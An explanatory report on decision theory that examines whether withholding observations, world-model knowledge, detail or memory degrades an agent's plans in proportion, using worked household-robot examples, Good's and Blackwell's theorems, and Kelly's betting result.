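# How restricting an agent's information affects the quality of its planning

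## What does it mean to restrict an agent's information, and how is a plan judged?

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some result, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. Planning means working out which actions to take, using what the agent can observe of its situation and what it knows about how the world responds to its actions. People often claim that taking away some of this information makes the agent's plans proportionally worse. The claim matters to alignment researchers because limiting what an AI system knows is one proposed way to keep it safe. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's methods for controlling a very capable AI, lists the idea under "stunting" and notes how hard it may be to limit a system enough to avoid danger while keeping it useful. How much such a limit would harm the system's planning depends on which version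 of the claim is true, if any.

Nobody can test the claim until "information", "worse" and "in proportion" mean something definite.

### A robot, a house and some notation

Suppose a robot brings tea from the kitchen to whoever ordered it, in a house that also has a hall, a study and a bedroom. The *state*, $s$, is everything about the house that matters to the job at a given moment, including where the robot is, where the customer is and whether the floor is wet. An *action*, $a$, is something the robot can do next, such as driving forward. Each action receives a *reward*, $r$, a number that rates the step by the standards of whoever set the task, for example +10 for delivering the tea, −1 for every minute on the way and −50 for breaking a vase. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of steps over which rewards count.

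A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action given everything observed so far. Most of the technical literature uses the word "plan" in this sense. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) do so in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* because a fixed sequence of actions will rarely run as expected when actions sometimes fail, so a useful plan has to cover whatever situation turns up. A fixed sequence carried out without observing anything along the way is a *blind plan*.

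The function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. States, actions, rewards and $T$ make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. An agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows which state it is in.

Real robots don't have direct access to the state. They receive an *observation*, $o$, such as a camera image or a bump on the fender, and several different states may fit it. This condition is called *partial observability*. Åström (1965) gave an early mathematical treatment in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. An MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state is now called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

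The last term is the *world model*, $\hat{T}$, which is the agent's own version of $T$ and may be wrong or incomplete. It need not be a separate piece of software. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that one can view even a bare policy as containing an implicit world model. For example, a robot that always slows down on wet tiles embodies some knowledge of slipperiness, even if no part of its code predicts a skid.

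### Four ways to restrict what the robot knows

Covering the robot's camera takes away its *observations*. It still knows how its wheels behave and how the rooms connect, but it can no longer check where it is.

A robot with a working camera may see a puddle and still drive into it at full speed because nobody told it that wet floors are slippery. It lacks *knowledge of how the world works*, or the dynamics. Zhu classifies the classical theory of control by whether the agent observes the state and, separately, whether it knows the dynamics. The two gaps need different remedies. A robot with tape over its camera has to estimate its position from memory and its other sensors, while one that doesn't know about wet floors has to learn from data or by skidding a few times. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) applies the same distinction to planners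 built on language models and tests them with both kinds of uncertainty present.

The distinction between not knowing how the world works and not seeing its current state depends partly on how the problem is formulated, though. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), treats which world the agent is in as another hidden part of the state. Under that formulation, a robot that doesn't know whether its wheels grip wet tiles faces the same formal problem as one that can't see whether the tiles are wet.

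A third restriction *coarsens the detail*. The robot learns that it is in the hall, but not where in the hall. This is a form of *garbling*, which means making a new signal from an old one by adding noise or dropping detail, without observing the world again. Whether this hurts depends on the task. Knowing the room is enough to decide whether to head for the study or the bedroom, but not enough to get past a vase on a narrow stand. *Task-relevant information* is information that could change which action is best for the task, and coarsening that preserves it does no harm. Zhu calls a summary of the agent's history "control sufficient" when an agent acting on the summary alone can do as well as one with the full history.

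Such summaries can be very small. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives an example with two possible actions, a target point on a plane, and a penalty equal to the squared distance between the outcome and the target. The agent can pick the better action for every possible target using three numbers computed from the observation history, without reconstructing the hidden state.

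Finally, one can withhold *memory*, so that the robot acts only on the current camera image. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines an agent as a policy, which picks an action based on the current memory state, and an update rule, which computes the next memory state from the old one, the action just taken and the new observation. Under this definition, withholding memory means reducing how much the memory state can hold.

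Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. They use a small example to show how memory helps. Four cells stand in a row, the third from the left is the goal, and the other three look identical. Moves east or west work 90% of the time and otherwise go the opposite way (a move into the end wall leaves the agent where it is). The agent starts in one of the three blank cells, each equally likely. It moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time. Although its view hasn't changed, the probability that it is in the far right cell has risen from 0.333 to 0.450 to 0.736, which an agent without memory could not work out from the blank cell it sees.

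### The belief state and how to update it

Those probabilities form a *belief state*, $b$: the probability the agent assigns to each possible state of the world, given what it has observed. An agent that computes its belief state correctly can throw the rest of its history away, since no further detail about past actions and observations would help it choose. The rule for the new belief $b'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$ comes from Bayes' theorem:

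$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\sum_s T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The sum is the predicted probability that the action led to $s'$. Multiplying by $O$ corrects this prediction using what the agent observed, and the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The robot is certainly in the kitchen and tries to drive into the hall. On a dry floor this works 90% of the time, and otherwise the wheels spin and it stays put. The prediction is therefore 0.9 for the hall and 0.1 for the kitchen. The robot's camera identifies the correct room 85% of the time and reports the other room 15% of the time. Suppose it now reports "kitchen". Multiplying each prediction by the probability of that report gives 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 for the hall and 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 for the kitchen. Dividing each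 by their sum, 0.22, gives 0.61 for the hall and 0.39 for the kitchen, so the robot is still more likely to be in the hall despite the camera's report.

With tape over the lens, the robot can't correct its belief, which stays at 0.9 for the hall. A gap in its world model can also make its belief wrong, even when the camera works. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet, so the drive works only half the time. A robot that knew this would compute 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the hall and 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the kitchen. Normalizing these gives 0.15 for the hall. A robot that doesn't know this still arrives at 0.61. Its camera works as well as before and its arithmetic is correct, but it is badly wrong about where it is because the belief update uses the world model.

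### What makes one plan better than another

The usual score for a policy is its expected total reward over the horizon, written $V^\pi$. *Regret* is how far $V^\pi$ falls short of the best achievable value, $V^*$. That best value can be defined either for an agent that sees everything or for one with the same restricted view.

Suppose the customer is in the study with probability 0.7 and in the bedroom with probability 0.3, and going to the wrong room wastes ten minutes. A robot that could see the customer would waste no time. A robot that can't see the customer does best by going to the study, which wastes three minutes on average. A badly programmed robot that tosses a coin wastes five on average. Meng and colleagues split regret into an irreducible part due to missing information (three minutes here) and an excess due to poor learning or poor choice (the coin-tossing robot's other two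 minutes).

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an alignment paper about systems that learn the wrong goal, uses a "restricted regret" that compares a policy only with others under the same limits. The coin-tossing robot's restricted regret would be two minutes. This is a fair way to grade a planner, but it can't measure how much a restriction hurts performance, because it excludes the three minutes lost to the restriction.

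The irreducible part can also be zero. If the study and the bedroom both open off the hall, the first move is the same whichever room the customer is in, so not knowing the room does no harm yet. Meng and colleagues prove that, in general, missing information does no harm exactly when one action is best in every state that has nonzero probability and is consistent with the observations.

A single score also combines different kinds of failure. The robot can deliver the tea less often, deliver it more slowly, or break things on the way. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) tested simulated household robots whose stored record of the house was accurate, incomplete or out of date. The best of their three planners completed 45% of its tasks, but scored only 37% when points were also deducted for using more actions than a human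 needed.

Damage is even easier to overlook. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movement. Depending on the model, only 40.6% to 57.8% of the runs that reached the goal did so without a collision. These robots had full use of their cameras, so the collisions were not caused by restricted information, but counting only arrivals would have missed them. Measuring only safety can also mislead, because an arm that never touches anything will look very safe. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, accounts for this in its definitions and combines success and safety to get four outcomes. Gaps in a world model are particularly relevant to damage because an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, as the survey *Towards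 Safe World Models* (2026) points out. For example, a robot that doesn't know floors can be slippery has no reason to slow down on one.

A good planner can often accept more of one of these losses to reduce another. In the tiger problem, a standard toy example that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse, an agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 each time and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and a new round begins. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open the other door. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a difference of five.

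Under those two rules, the average number of listens per round rises from about 2.7 to about 15, while the chance of opening the right door falls only from 97.0% to 95.7%. Judging the agent only by how often it succeeds would therefore make worse hearing seem to matter little.

### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The weak form of the claim is that less information never helps and usually hurts. The *value of information* is the expected payoff of the best plan with a piece of information minus that of the best plan without it, so the weak form means that this value is never negative and usually positive. For an ideal planner, this can be tested by mathematical proof.

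The strong form adds that the loss is proportional to what is withheld, so hiding twice as much doubles the loss. It could be false even if the weak form is true. It also has no definite meaning until we choose a unit for "what is withheld". One candidate is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Others are the share of the state's variables that the agent can't see, the accuracy of its sensors, and the error in its world model, which is some measure of the gap between $\hat{T}$ and $T$.

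These do not agree, even in the tiger problem. The table compares both versions with an agent that always knows where the tiger is and so earns 10 every round. It counts all rewards equally, however late they come.

| | 85% accurate hearing | 65% accurate hearing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are wrong | 15% | 35% | 2.3 times |
| Bits missing from a single report | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.5 times |
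| Variables hidden | 1 | 1 | none |
| Error in the world model | 0 | 0 | none |
| Regret per round | 6.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 times |

The world-model row stays at zero because the agent knows exactly how unreliable its hearing is. For the robot whose world model leaves out slippery floors, all of the missing information would be in the model, since nothing is hidden from its camera. One weakness of measuring information in bits is that the total includes details irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the vase, when only its position matters to a robot trying to get past it.

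## Can an ideal planner ever lose by knowing more?

An ideal planner assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure about, updates them by Bayes' theorem and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Less information never helps such a planner, and this half of the weak claim is a theorem. The other half, that less information usually hurts, depends on the task, and for many tasks the loss is exactly zero.

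### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), that an agent with the chance to make a free observation before acting always expects to do at least as well by making it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability that uses more evidence, if one that uses less follows just as correctly from the evidence it uses. Ramsey (1990) had already given a version of the proof in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note written in the 1920s but not published until 1990. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another version to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

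All of these proofs rely on an agent's ability to ignore what it observes. It can still do whatever it would have done without the observation, so its best option can't get worse.

The algebra takes a few lines. Let $b(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, $r(a,s)$ the payoff of action $a$ in that state, and $\Pr(o \mid s)$ the probability of observing $o$ there. Define

$$g(o,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr(o \mid s)\,r(a,s).$$

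Without the observation, the agent has to pick one action for all cases:

$$V_{\text{without}} = \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,r(a,s) = \max_a \sum_o g(o,a).$$

The two expressions are equal because the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1 in every state. With the observation, the agent can pick a different action for each $o$:

$$V_{\text{with}} = \sum_o \max_a g(o,a).$$

(Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of $o$, and averaging over observations multiplies by it again, so it cancels.) Suppose $a^*$ is the best action without looking. For every $o$, $g(o,a^*)$ is at most $\max_a g(o,a)$. Summing over $o$ gives $V_{\text{without}} \le V_{\text{with}}$, and the difference is the value of information.

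Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that chooses the best tax regime separately for each American state can't produce a lower total income than one that applies a single regime to the whole country, because it could always choose that regime for every state.

The proof also works if $a$ stands for a whole policy involving many observations and actions, since an agent with the extra observation can still follow any policy available without it. Good pointed out that consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the proof covers memory. It also covers learning that wet floors are slippery, if we treat the way the world works as a hidden part of the state and the agent had some probability for it beforehand. The theorem therefore applies to all four ways of restricting the tea-carrying robot.

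### A worked example

As before, a robot that can't see its customer does best by going to the study, which wastes ten minutes 30% of the time. This time, the hall also has a microphone that indicates the correct room 85% of the time, whichever room that is.

| Customer is in | Microphone indicates | Probability | Minutes wasted without microphone | Minutes wasted with microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
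| Study | Study | 0.595 | 0 | 0 |
| Study | Bedroom | 0.105 | 0 | 10 |
| Bedroom | Study | 0.045 | 10 | 10 |
| Bedroom | Bedroom | 0.255 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | | 3.0 | 1.5 |

When the microphone indicates the study, the probability that the customer is there rises to 0.595/0.64 = 0.93. When it indicates the bedroom, that probability falls to 0.105/0.36 = 0.29. The robot should therefore go to whichever room the microphone indicates, which saves an average of 1.5 minutes per trip compared with having no microphone.

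In 10.5% of trips, though, the microphone sends the robot away from the correct room, which it would have chosen without the microphone. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which is about expected payoffs. Ahmed and Salow note that a free tip can still mislead. A microphone that was wrong 85% of the time would also be worth 1.5 minutes, provided the robot knew this and went to the room the microphone didn't indicate.

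Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the theorem with a graph that Ramsey had also drawn. The horizontal axis shows the agent's probability for one of the states, and the vertical axis shows the expected payoff of its best action. Each action gives a straight line, and the agent always uses the highest one, so the payoff follows a curve that bends upwards (a convex function). An observation replaces one point on the horizontal axis with several points spread around it. In the example, 0.7 becomes 0.93 with probability 0.64 and 0.29 with probability 0.36, which still average 0.7. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height at the spread-out points is never lower than the height at their average. Skyrms shows that the theorem requires only that the agent's present probabilities equal the average of the ones it expects to have after the observation. The observation need not arrive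 as a clear-cut report.

### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with not having it. Many restrictions instead leave the agent with a poorer signal, so we need to know when one signal is poorer than another.

The statistician David Blackwell answered this question for all tasks. He proved that, given two signals X and Y about the same state, an ideal planner does at least as well with X as with Y in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and prior probabilities, if and only if Y is a garbling of X.

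A small example from QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows what garbling does. Suppose a sensor has three readings: "study", "unclear" and "bedroom". If the customer is in the study, these come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and if the customer is in the bedroom, 10%, 30% and 60%. Now replace every "unclear" with the result of a coin toss between the two rooms. In matrix form, with a row for each room, this is

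$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new signal is right 75% of the time. The middle matrix describes the garbling, and its entries do not depend on where the customer actually is.

A garbled sensor can't be better than the original, because an agent with the three-reading sensor can toss the coin itself and then do whatever it would have done with the two-reading one. If both rooms are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the study is 6/7, 1/2 or 1/7 after a reading from the three-reading sensor, but only 3/4 or 1/4 after a reading from the garbled one. Garbling averages the agent's possible beliefs, which pulls them towards the initial 1/2, and an agent with only the garbled reading can't get from 3/4 back to 6/7 by processing it further.

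The converse is much harder to prove. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved it for two possible states and left the general case open. According to *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024), Blackwell credited part of the general result to Sherman and Stein, who both published in 1951. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) then gave a new proof that also allowed infinitely many outcomes. The converse matters here because it implies that when neither of two signals is a garbling of the other, each is better than the other for some task.

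### Most pairs of signals have no ranking

Suppose the customer is equally likely to be in either room, and the robot can have one of two microphones. The bedroom microphone picks up the customer half the time when they are in the bedroom, and never when they are in the study. The study microphone does the same for the study. QuantEcon uses this pair of signals in abstract form. Each microphone provides 0.31 bits of information about where the customer is.

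The table gives the average number of minutes wasted under two sets of costs.

| | Wrong trip to study wastes 2, to bedroom 8 | Wrong trip to study wastes 6, to bedroom 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No microphone | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Bedroom microphone | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Study microphone | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the costs in the left column, the robot should go to the study unless the probability that the customer is there drops below 20%. Hearing the customer through the bedroom microphone reduces that probability to zero. The study microphone can reduce it only to a third, so it is useless. With the costs in the right column, the robot should go to the bedroom unless the probability that the customer is in the study is above 60%, and the study microphone is more useful. Which microphone gives the robot less information therefore depends on the costs.

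Counting bits doesn't solve the problem. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example that we can translate into the house. The customer is out with probability 3/8, in the study with probability 3/8 and in the bedroom with probability 1/4. The robot earns 1 for going to the room the customer is in and 0 otherwise. There are two noise sensors to choose from:

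- The fine sensor is always silent when the customer is out, silent a third of the time when they are in the study, and never silent when they are in the bedroom.
- The coarse sensor is silent two thirds of the time when the customer is either out or in the study, and never silent when they are in the bedroom.

The fine sensor provides about 0.66 bits of information about the customer's whereabouts, and the coarse one about 0.31. Yet the robot finds the customer half of the time with the coarse sensor and only 3/8 of the time with the fine one, no more often than if it had no sensor and always went to the study. Much of the fine sensor's information is about whether the customer is out, in which case no action earns a reward.

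The coarse sensor can be made from the fine one by blurring its input. Whenever the customer is out or is in the study, the fine sensor responds to a random choice between those two possibilities, regardless of which is true. The coarse sensor is not a garbling of the fine one, which would blur the output instead and could never help. Rauh and colleagues call it surprising that blurring the input can help even when it only drops detail, and they take such cases as a sign of how hard it is to formalise what it means to "know more".

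Blackwell gave an example of how rare a ranking can be. A customer is in one of three rooms in a row. One sensor beeps 0% of the time if the customer is in the first room, 50% in the middle one and 100% in the last. A second sensor beeps 49%, 50% and 52% of the time. The second sensor is not a garbling of the first, even though it is close to pure noise and seems far worse. Any yes-or-no garbling of the first sensor must have a beep rate for the middle room exactly halfway between the other two, and halfway between 49% and 52% is 50.5%. Changing the middle rate from 50.5% to 50% is therefore enough to remove the ranking.

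The agent's beliefs also show this. If the three rooms are equally likely at first, the probability of the middle room stays exactly a third whether or not the good sensor beeps, so that sensor is useless for a task that depends only on whether the customer is in the middle room. The noisy sensor changes that probability very slightly, which helps an agent that was already close to choosing differently.

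Narrowing the range of tasks makes more pairs of information sources comparable. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes Lehmann's ranking, which applies to tasks where states and actions both have a natural order and higher actions suit higher states, such as choosing a higher speed when the floor has more grip. It ranks more pairs than Blackwell's does. Changing how the agent judges its options can also make more pairs comparable. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) finds this for an agent that doesn't know the prior probabilities and judges each action by the worst case that fits the data.

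Some of the restrictions in this report reduce the agent's information whatever the task. Taping over the camera, rounding the agent's position readings to the nearest room and deleting part of its memory are all garblings of what the agent had before, so an ideal planner can't gain from any of them. Replacing one sensor with another usually isn't a garbling, and could make plans better or worse depending on the task.

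### When hiding an observation costs nothing

A garbling that removes information may still do no harm. An observation has zero value when one action is among the best after every possible reading. The agent might learn a lot from it, but can take that action whatever it learns.

In the earlier example, the customer is in the study with probability 0.7. Suppose the hall microphone is right only 65% of the time. If it indicates the bedroom, the probability of the study falls to 0.56. The study is still the better bet, so the microphone doesn't change the robot's choice, and the robot would lose nothing without it. The same is true of any accuracy between 50% and 70%.

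This depends on the robot having only two rooms to choose from. Suppose instead that it can wait anywhere along a ten-metre corridor with the study at one end and the bedroom at the other, and its penalty is the square of its distance from the customer's door. The best place to wait is then 3 metres from the study. If the 65% microphone indicates the study, the best place moves to 1.9 metres from it, and if it indicates the bedroom, to 4.4 metres. The microphone that was worthless for choosing a room now has a positive value, because every change in belief changes the best action. Ramsey's proof assumed a smooth choice of this kind, so he concluded that an observation that carries no penalty always has a positive value unless it is irrelevant. When an agent can adjust its actions more finely, fewer relevant observations are worthless to it.

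### A test that needs no numbers

An *influence diagram* can sometimes show that an observation is worthless, even when the probabilities and payoffs are unknown. It is a drawing of a decision problem, with a node for each variable, one for the decision and one for the payoff. Arrows show what directly depends on what, and an arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides.

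*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. Arrows run from an applicant's race to their high school, from high school to the quality of their education, and from quality of education to their actual grade. The decision is the predicted grade. The payoff is accuracy, which has arrows from both the predicted and the actual grade. The model observes the applicant's high school and gender, so both have arrows into the decision. In this made-up population, gender affects nothing else.

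To test an observation, treat the decision and all the *other* observations as known. Then trace every route from the observation to the payoff, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check whether something blocks it:

- A known variable blocks a route that passes through it, unless two arrows on the route meet head to head there.
- Where two arrows do meet head to head, they block the route unless that variable, or something downstream of it, is known.

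If every route is blocked (the technical term is *d-separated*), the observation has no value for any probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. Gender has two routes to accuracy. The first runs directly through the predicted grade, which is known and so blocks it. The second runs through the predicted grade, the high school, education and the actual grade. On this route, both arrows point into the predicted grade, so knowing that grade opens the route there, but the high school is also known and blocks it. Hiding gender therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. Hiding the high school may reduce it, because the high school has an open route through education and the actual grade.

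The same diagram shows that the value of one observation can depend on what else is hidden. If the model already observes the applicant's high school, learning their race adds nothing, because race affects grades only through the school. But race may improve the model's accuracy if the school is hidden. Testing each restriction separately therefore doesn't always reveal how much a set of them will reduce performance.

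Earlier researchers had shown that an observation is worthless whenever the test finds no open route. Everitt and colleagues proved that when the test does find one, the observation has value for some probabilities and payoffs, though not necessarily the actual ones, so no test of this kind could do better. The 65% microphone, for example, passes the test but is worthless for choosing a room. The proof covers only a single decision, though the paper credits Lee and Bareinboim with a criterion for several. The diagram can show whether an observation could have value, but not how much.

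### What the theorems assume

Good's inequality uses the agent's own probabilities, so by itself it guarantees only that the agent *expects* to gain from looking. For the agent to actually gain on average, its probabilities have to match how often things happen. According to Torsell, Hosiasson made both versions of the argument in 1931, one for a bettor's expected gains and one for actual gains when the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, similarly point out that an agent can get the most out of a signal only if it knows or estimates both the prior probabilities and how the signal depends on the state.

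Altogether, the claim that an ideal planner never loses by knowing more relies on five assumptions:

- Information is free: it costs no money, time or opportunity, and getting it doesn't alter the situation.
- Processing is unlimited, so the agent always finds the correct updated probabilities and the best action.
- The agent's prior probabilities and world model are right, including its model of how observations arise.
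- The agent's preferences are consistent over time, so it later acts on the goals it had when it chose to look.
- Nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the agent knows.

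## Does the loss grow in proportion to what is withheld?

In general, the loss does not grow in proportion to the information withheld, even for an ideal planner that satisfies all five assumptions. Depending on the task, the first small amount of information may provide none of the total benefit or a large share of it, and some tasks become impossible once the agent receives less than a fixed amount. Exact proportionality occurs only under special conditions.

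### How close the agent is to choosing differently

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, measure information by how far it shifts the agent's beliefs. They show that the value of a small shift depends mostly on what the agent would have done without it. One of their examples has two states and three worthwhile actions. In the house, the two states could be the customer being in the study or the bedroom, and the three actions could be going to the study, going to the bedroom, or leaving the tea on a table in the hall.

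| | Customer in study | Customer in bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Go to study | 3 | 0 |
| Leave tea in hall | 2 | 2 |
| Go to bedroom | 0 | 2.5 |

If $p$ is the probability that the customer is in the bedroom, the best action has an expected payoff of

$$v(p) = \max\{3(1-p),\; 2,\; 5p/2\}.$$

The study is best up to $p = 1/3$, the hall table between 1/3 and 4/5, and the bedroom above 4/5. (A later passage in the paper puts the points of indifference at 1/2 and 3/4, which doesn't fit these payoffs.)

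Suppose the robot starts at $p = 1/2$ and hears a signal that is equally likely to raise or lower $p$ by $e$. The signal is worth

$$\tfrac12 v(\tfrac12+e) + \tfrac12 v(\tfrac12-e) - v(\tfrac12).$$

For any $e$ up to 1/6, the robot leaves the tea in the hall whatever the signal, so the signal is worth nothing. At $e = 0.25$, a fall in the probability to 0.25 makes the study the best choice, with an expected payoff of 2.25. After a rise to 0.75, the robot still chooses the hall, with an expected payoff of 2. The average is 2.125, so the signal is worth 0.125. At $e = 0.5$, the signal reveals where the customer is, and the robot earns 3 or 2.5, an average gain of 0.75. Doubling $e$ from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore makes the signal six times as valuable.

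A robot that starts at $p = 4/5$, by contrast, is indifferent between the hall table and the bedroom, so any increase in $p$ makes the bedroom strictly better. A small signal is worth $1.25e$, with no initial range where it is worthless.

De Lara and Gossner call an agent *confident* if its best action stays the best for all beliefs close to its current one, *undecided* if two or more actions are tied for best, and *flexible* if its best action changes smoothly with its belief. They prove that a flexible agent's gain from information lies between two fixed multiples of the expected squared change in its belief.

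The flexible robot can wait anywhere along a ten-metre corridor. If it believes with probability $q$ that the customer is in the study, its expected penalty at the best waiting place is $100q(1-q)$. A signal that shifts $q$ by $e$ in either direction reduces this penalty by exactly $100e^2$ on average. The reduction depends on the square of $e$ because a small shift in belief moves the best waiting place only slightly, and being slightly out of place adds very little to the penalty.

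The same agent can be in any of these positions at different times. De Lara and Gossner give the example of someone deciding whether to insure a valuable item when the insurer charges a fixed fee plus an amount that rises with the cover. If the risk of loss is low, the owner doesn't insure, and slightly better information about the risk is worthless. At a certain threshold, the owner is indifferent between insuring and not insuring, and the information's value is proportional to how far it shifts the owner's belief about the risk. Above the threshold, the owner insures and uses the information only to adjust the amount of cover, so its value is proportional to the square of that shift.

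### One microphone, three tasks

These differences remain if we measure information in bits. Suppose the customer is equally likely to be in either room, and the robot has a microphone that indicates the correct room with a fixed accuracy. The table shows how much of a perfect microphone's benefit the robot gets in each of three tasks. In the last task, the robot has to pick a room and a wrong trip wastes ten minutes, so at the start it has no reason to prefer either room.

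| Accuracy | Share of the full bit | Benefit with the hall table as an option | Benefit when waiting in the corridor | Benefit when picking a room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| 67% | 8% | 0% | 11% | 33% |
| 75% | 19% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% | 63% | 64% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the perfect microphone with the 90% one removes 47% of the information. The robot then loses 20% of the benefit if it has to pick a room, and 36% or 37% in the other two tasks. Replacing the perfect microphone with the 67% one removes 92% of the information. The room-picking robot then loses two thirds of the benefit, and the robot with the hall table loses all of it.

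The corridor task comes closest to the strong claim. For a small shift $e$ away from even odds, the signal carries about $2.9e^2$ bits and its value is also proportional to $e^2$, so the value per bit is nearly constant at first. For the room-picking robot, value is proportional to $e$, and therefore roughly to the square root of the number of bits, so the first hundredth of a bit is worth far more than the last.

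### Is the first bit of information always worthless?

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz suggested in 1984 that a small amount of information generally has no value at the margin. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) explains that, because free information never hurts, returns must increase over some range if the first small amount is worth nothing and the whole is worth something. On that view, a restriction that leaves an agent only a little information is almost as bad as one that leaves it none.

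The room-picking robot is a counterexample, and Radner and Stiglitz themselves gave a few cases that break their assumptions. In *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, Chade and Schlee (2002) point out that the original result assumes finite numbers of states and signals, which excludes most models of how people choose what information to buy. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition that involves only the signal. If the expected shift in belief vanishes faster than the "quantity" of information as both approach zero, the marginal value of that quantity starts at zero for everyone, whatever their goals.

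The answer therefore depends largely on how we measure the information withheld. One natural measure is how long the agent gets to observe. De Lara and Gossner analyze an agent that watches a noisy reading whose average drifts upwards in one state but not in the other. In a short time $\theta$, its belief shifts by an amount of order $\sqrt{\theta}$. As $\theta$ shrinks, the value of observing per second approaches zero for a confident agent and a finite, positive amount for a flexible one, and it grows without limit for an undecided one.

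The result changes if the evidence comes in sudden events. Suppose the customer coughs now and then, and the microphone picks up more of the coughs when the customer is in the bedroom. The chance of hearing a cough in a short time is proportional to that time, and each cough heard shifts the robot's belief by a fixed amount. If one cough would change where the robot goes, even a confident robot gains in proportion to how long it listens, at least for short times.

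Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the trouble comes from fixing one family of signals in advance. Signals that carry the same number of bits can differ in how useful they are for the agent's task. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent gets the most useful one, each further bit adds no more value than the one before, and the first always has positive value, provided the agent has at least two actions worth considering. If the agent instead gets the least useful signal and has finitely many actions, the first bits are worthless from almost any starting belief.

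The proof relies on mixing signals. When the robot has the hall table as an option, the 67% microphone gives it 0.082 bits, which are worth nothing. A sensor that reveals the customer's room 8.2% of the time and otherwise gives no reading also provides 0.082 bits on average, but these are worth 8.2% of 0.75, or about 0.06.

In a one-off decision, hiding complete observations at random causes a loss exactly proportional to the share hidden. If a random fault deletes 30% of the readings and the agent can tell when one is missing, the agent loses 30% of their value. Someone who chooses what to leave in can do at least as well, so they can always remove half the bits while losing at most half the benefit. But a bad choice can destroy all the benefit while leaving plenty of bits.

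### Proportional loss: the gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956) found a case where each bit of information is equally valuable. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, a gambler bets at even money on baseball games between evenly matched teams, and receives tips about the results over a private wire before the bookmakers hear them. If the tips are always right, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles their capital every time.

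If a tip is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p = 1-q$, betting everything leads to ruin sooner or later. Suppose the gambler bets a fraction $\ell$ of their capital each time. In the long run, the number of doublings per bet is

$$G = q\log_2(1+\ell) + p\log_2(1-\ell).$$

This is highest at $\ell = q - p$, where it equals

$$G_{\max} = 1 + p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q.$$

The right-hand side is also the number of bits in each tip. If tips are right 75% of the time, the gambler should bet half their capital on each game. Each tip carries 0.19 bits, and the capital grows by 0.19 doublings per bet. Kelly proves the same for games with any number of outcomes. Even if the odds don't match the true probabilities, the wire raises the growth rate by exactly its information rate, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut.

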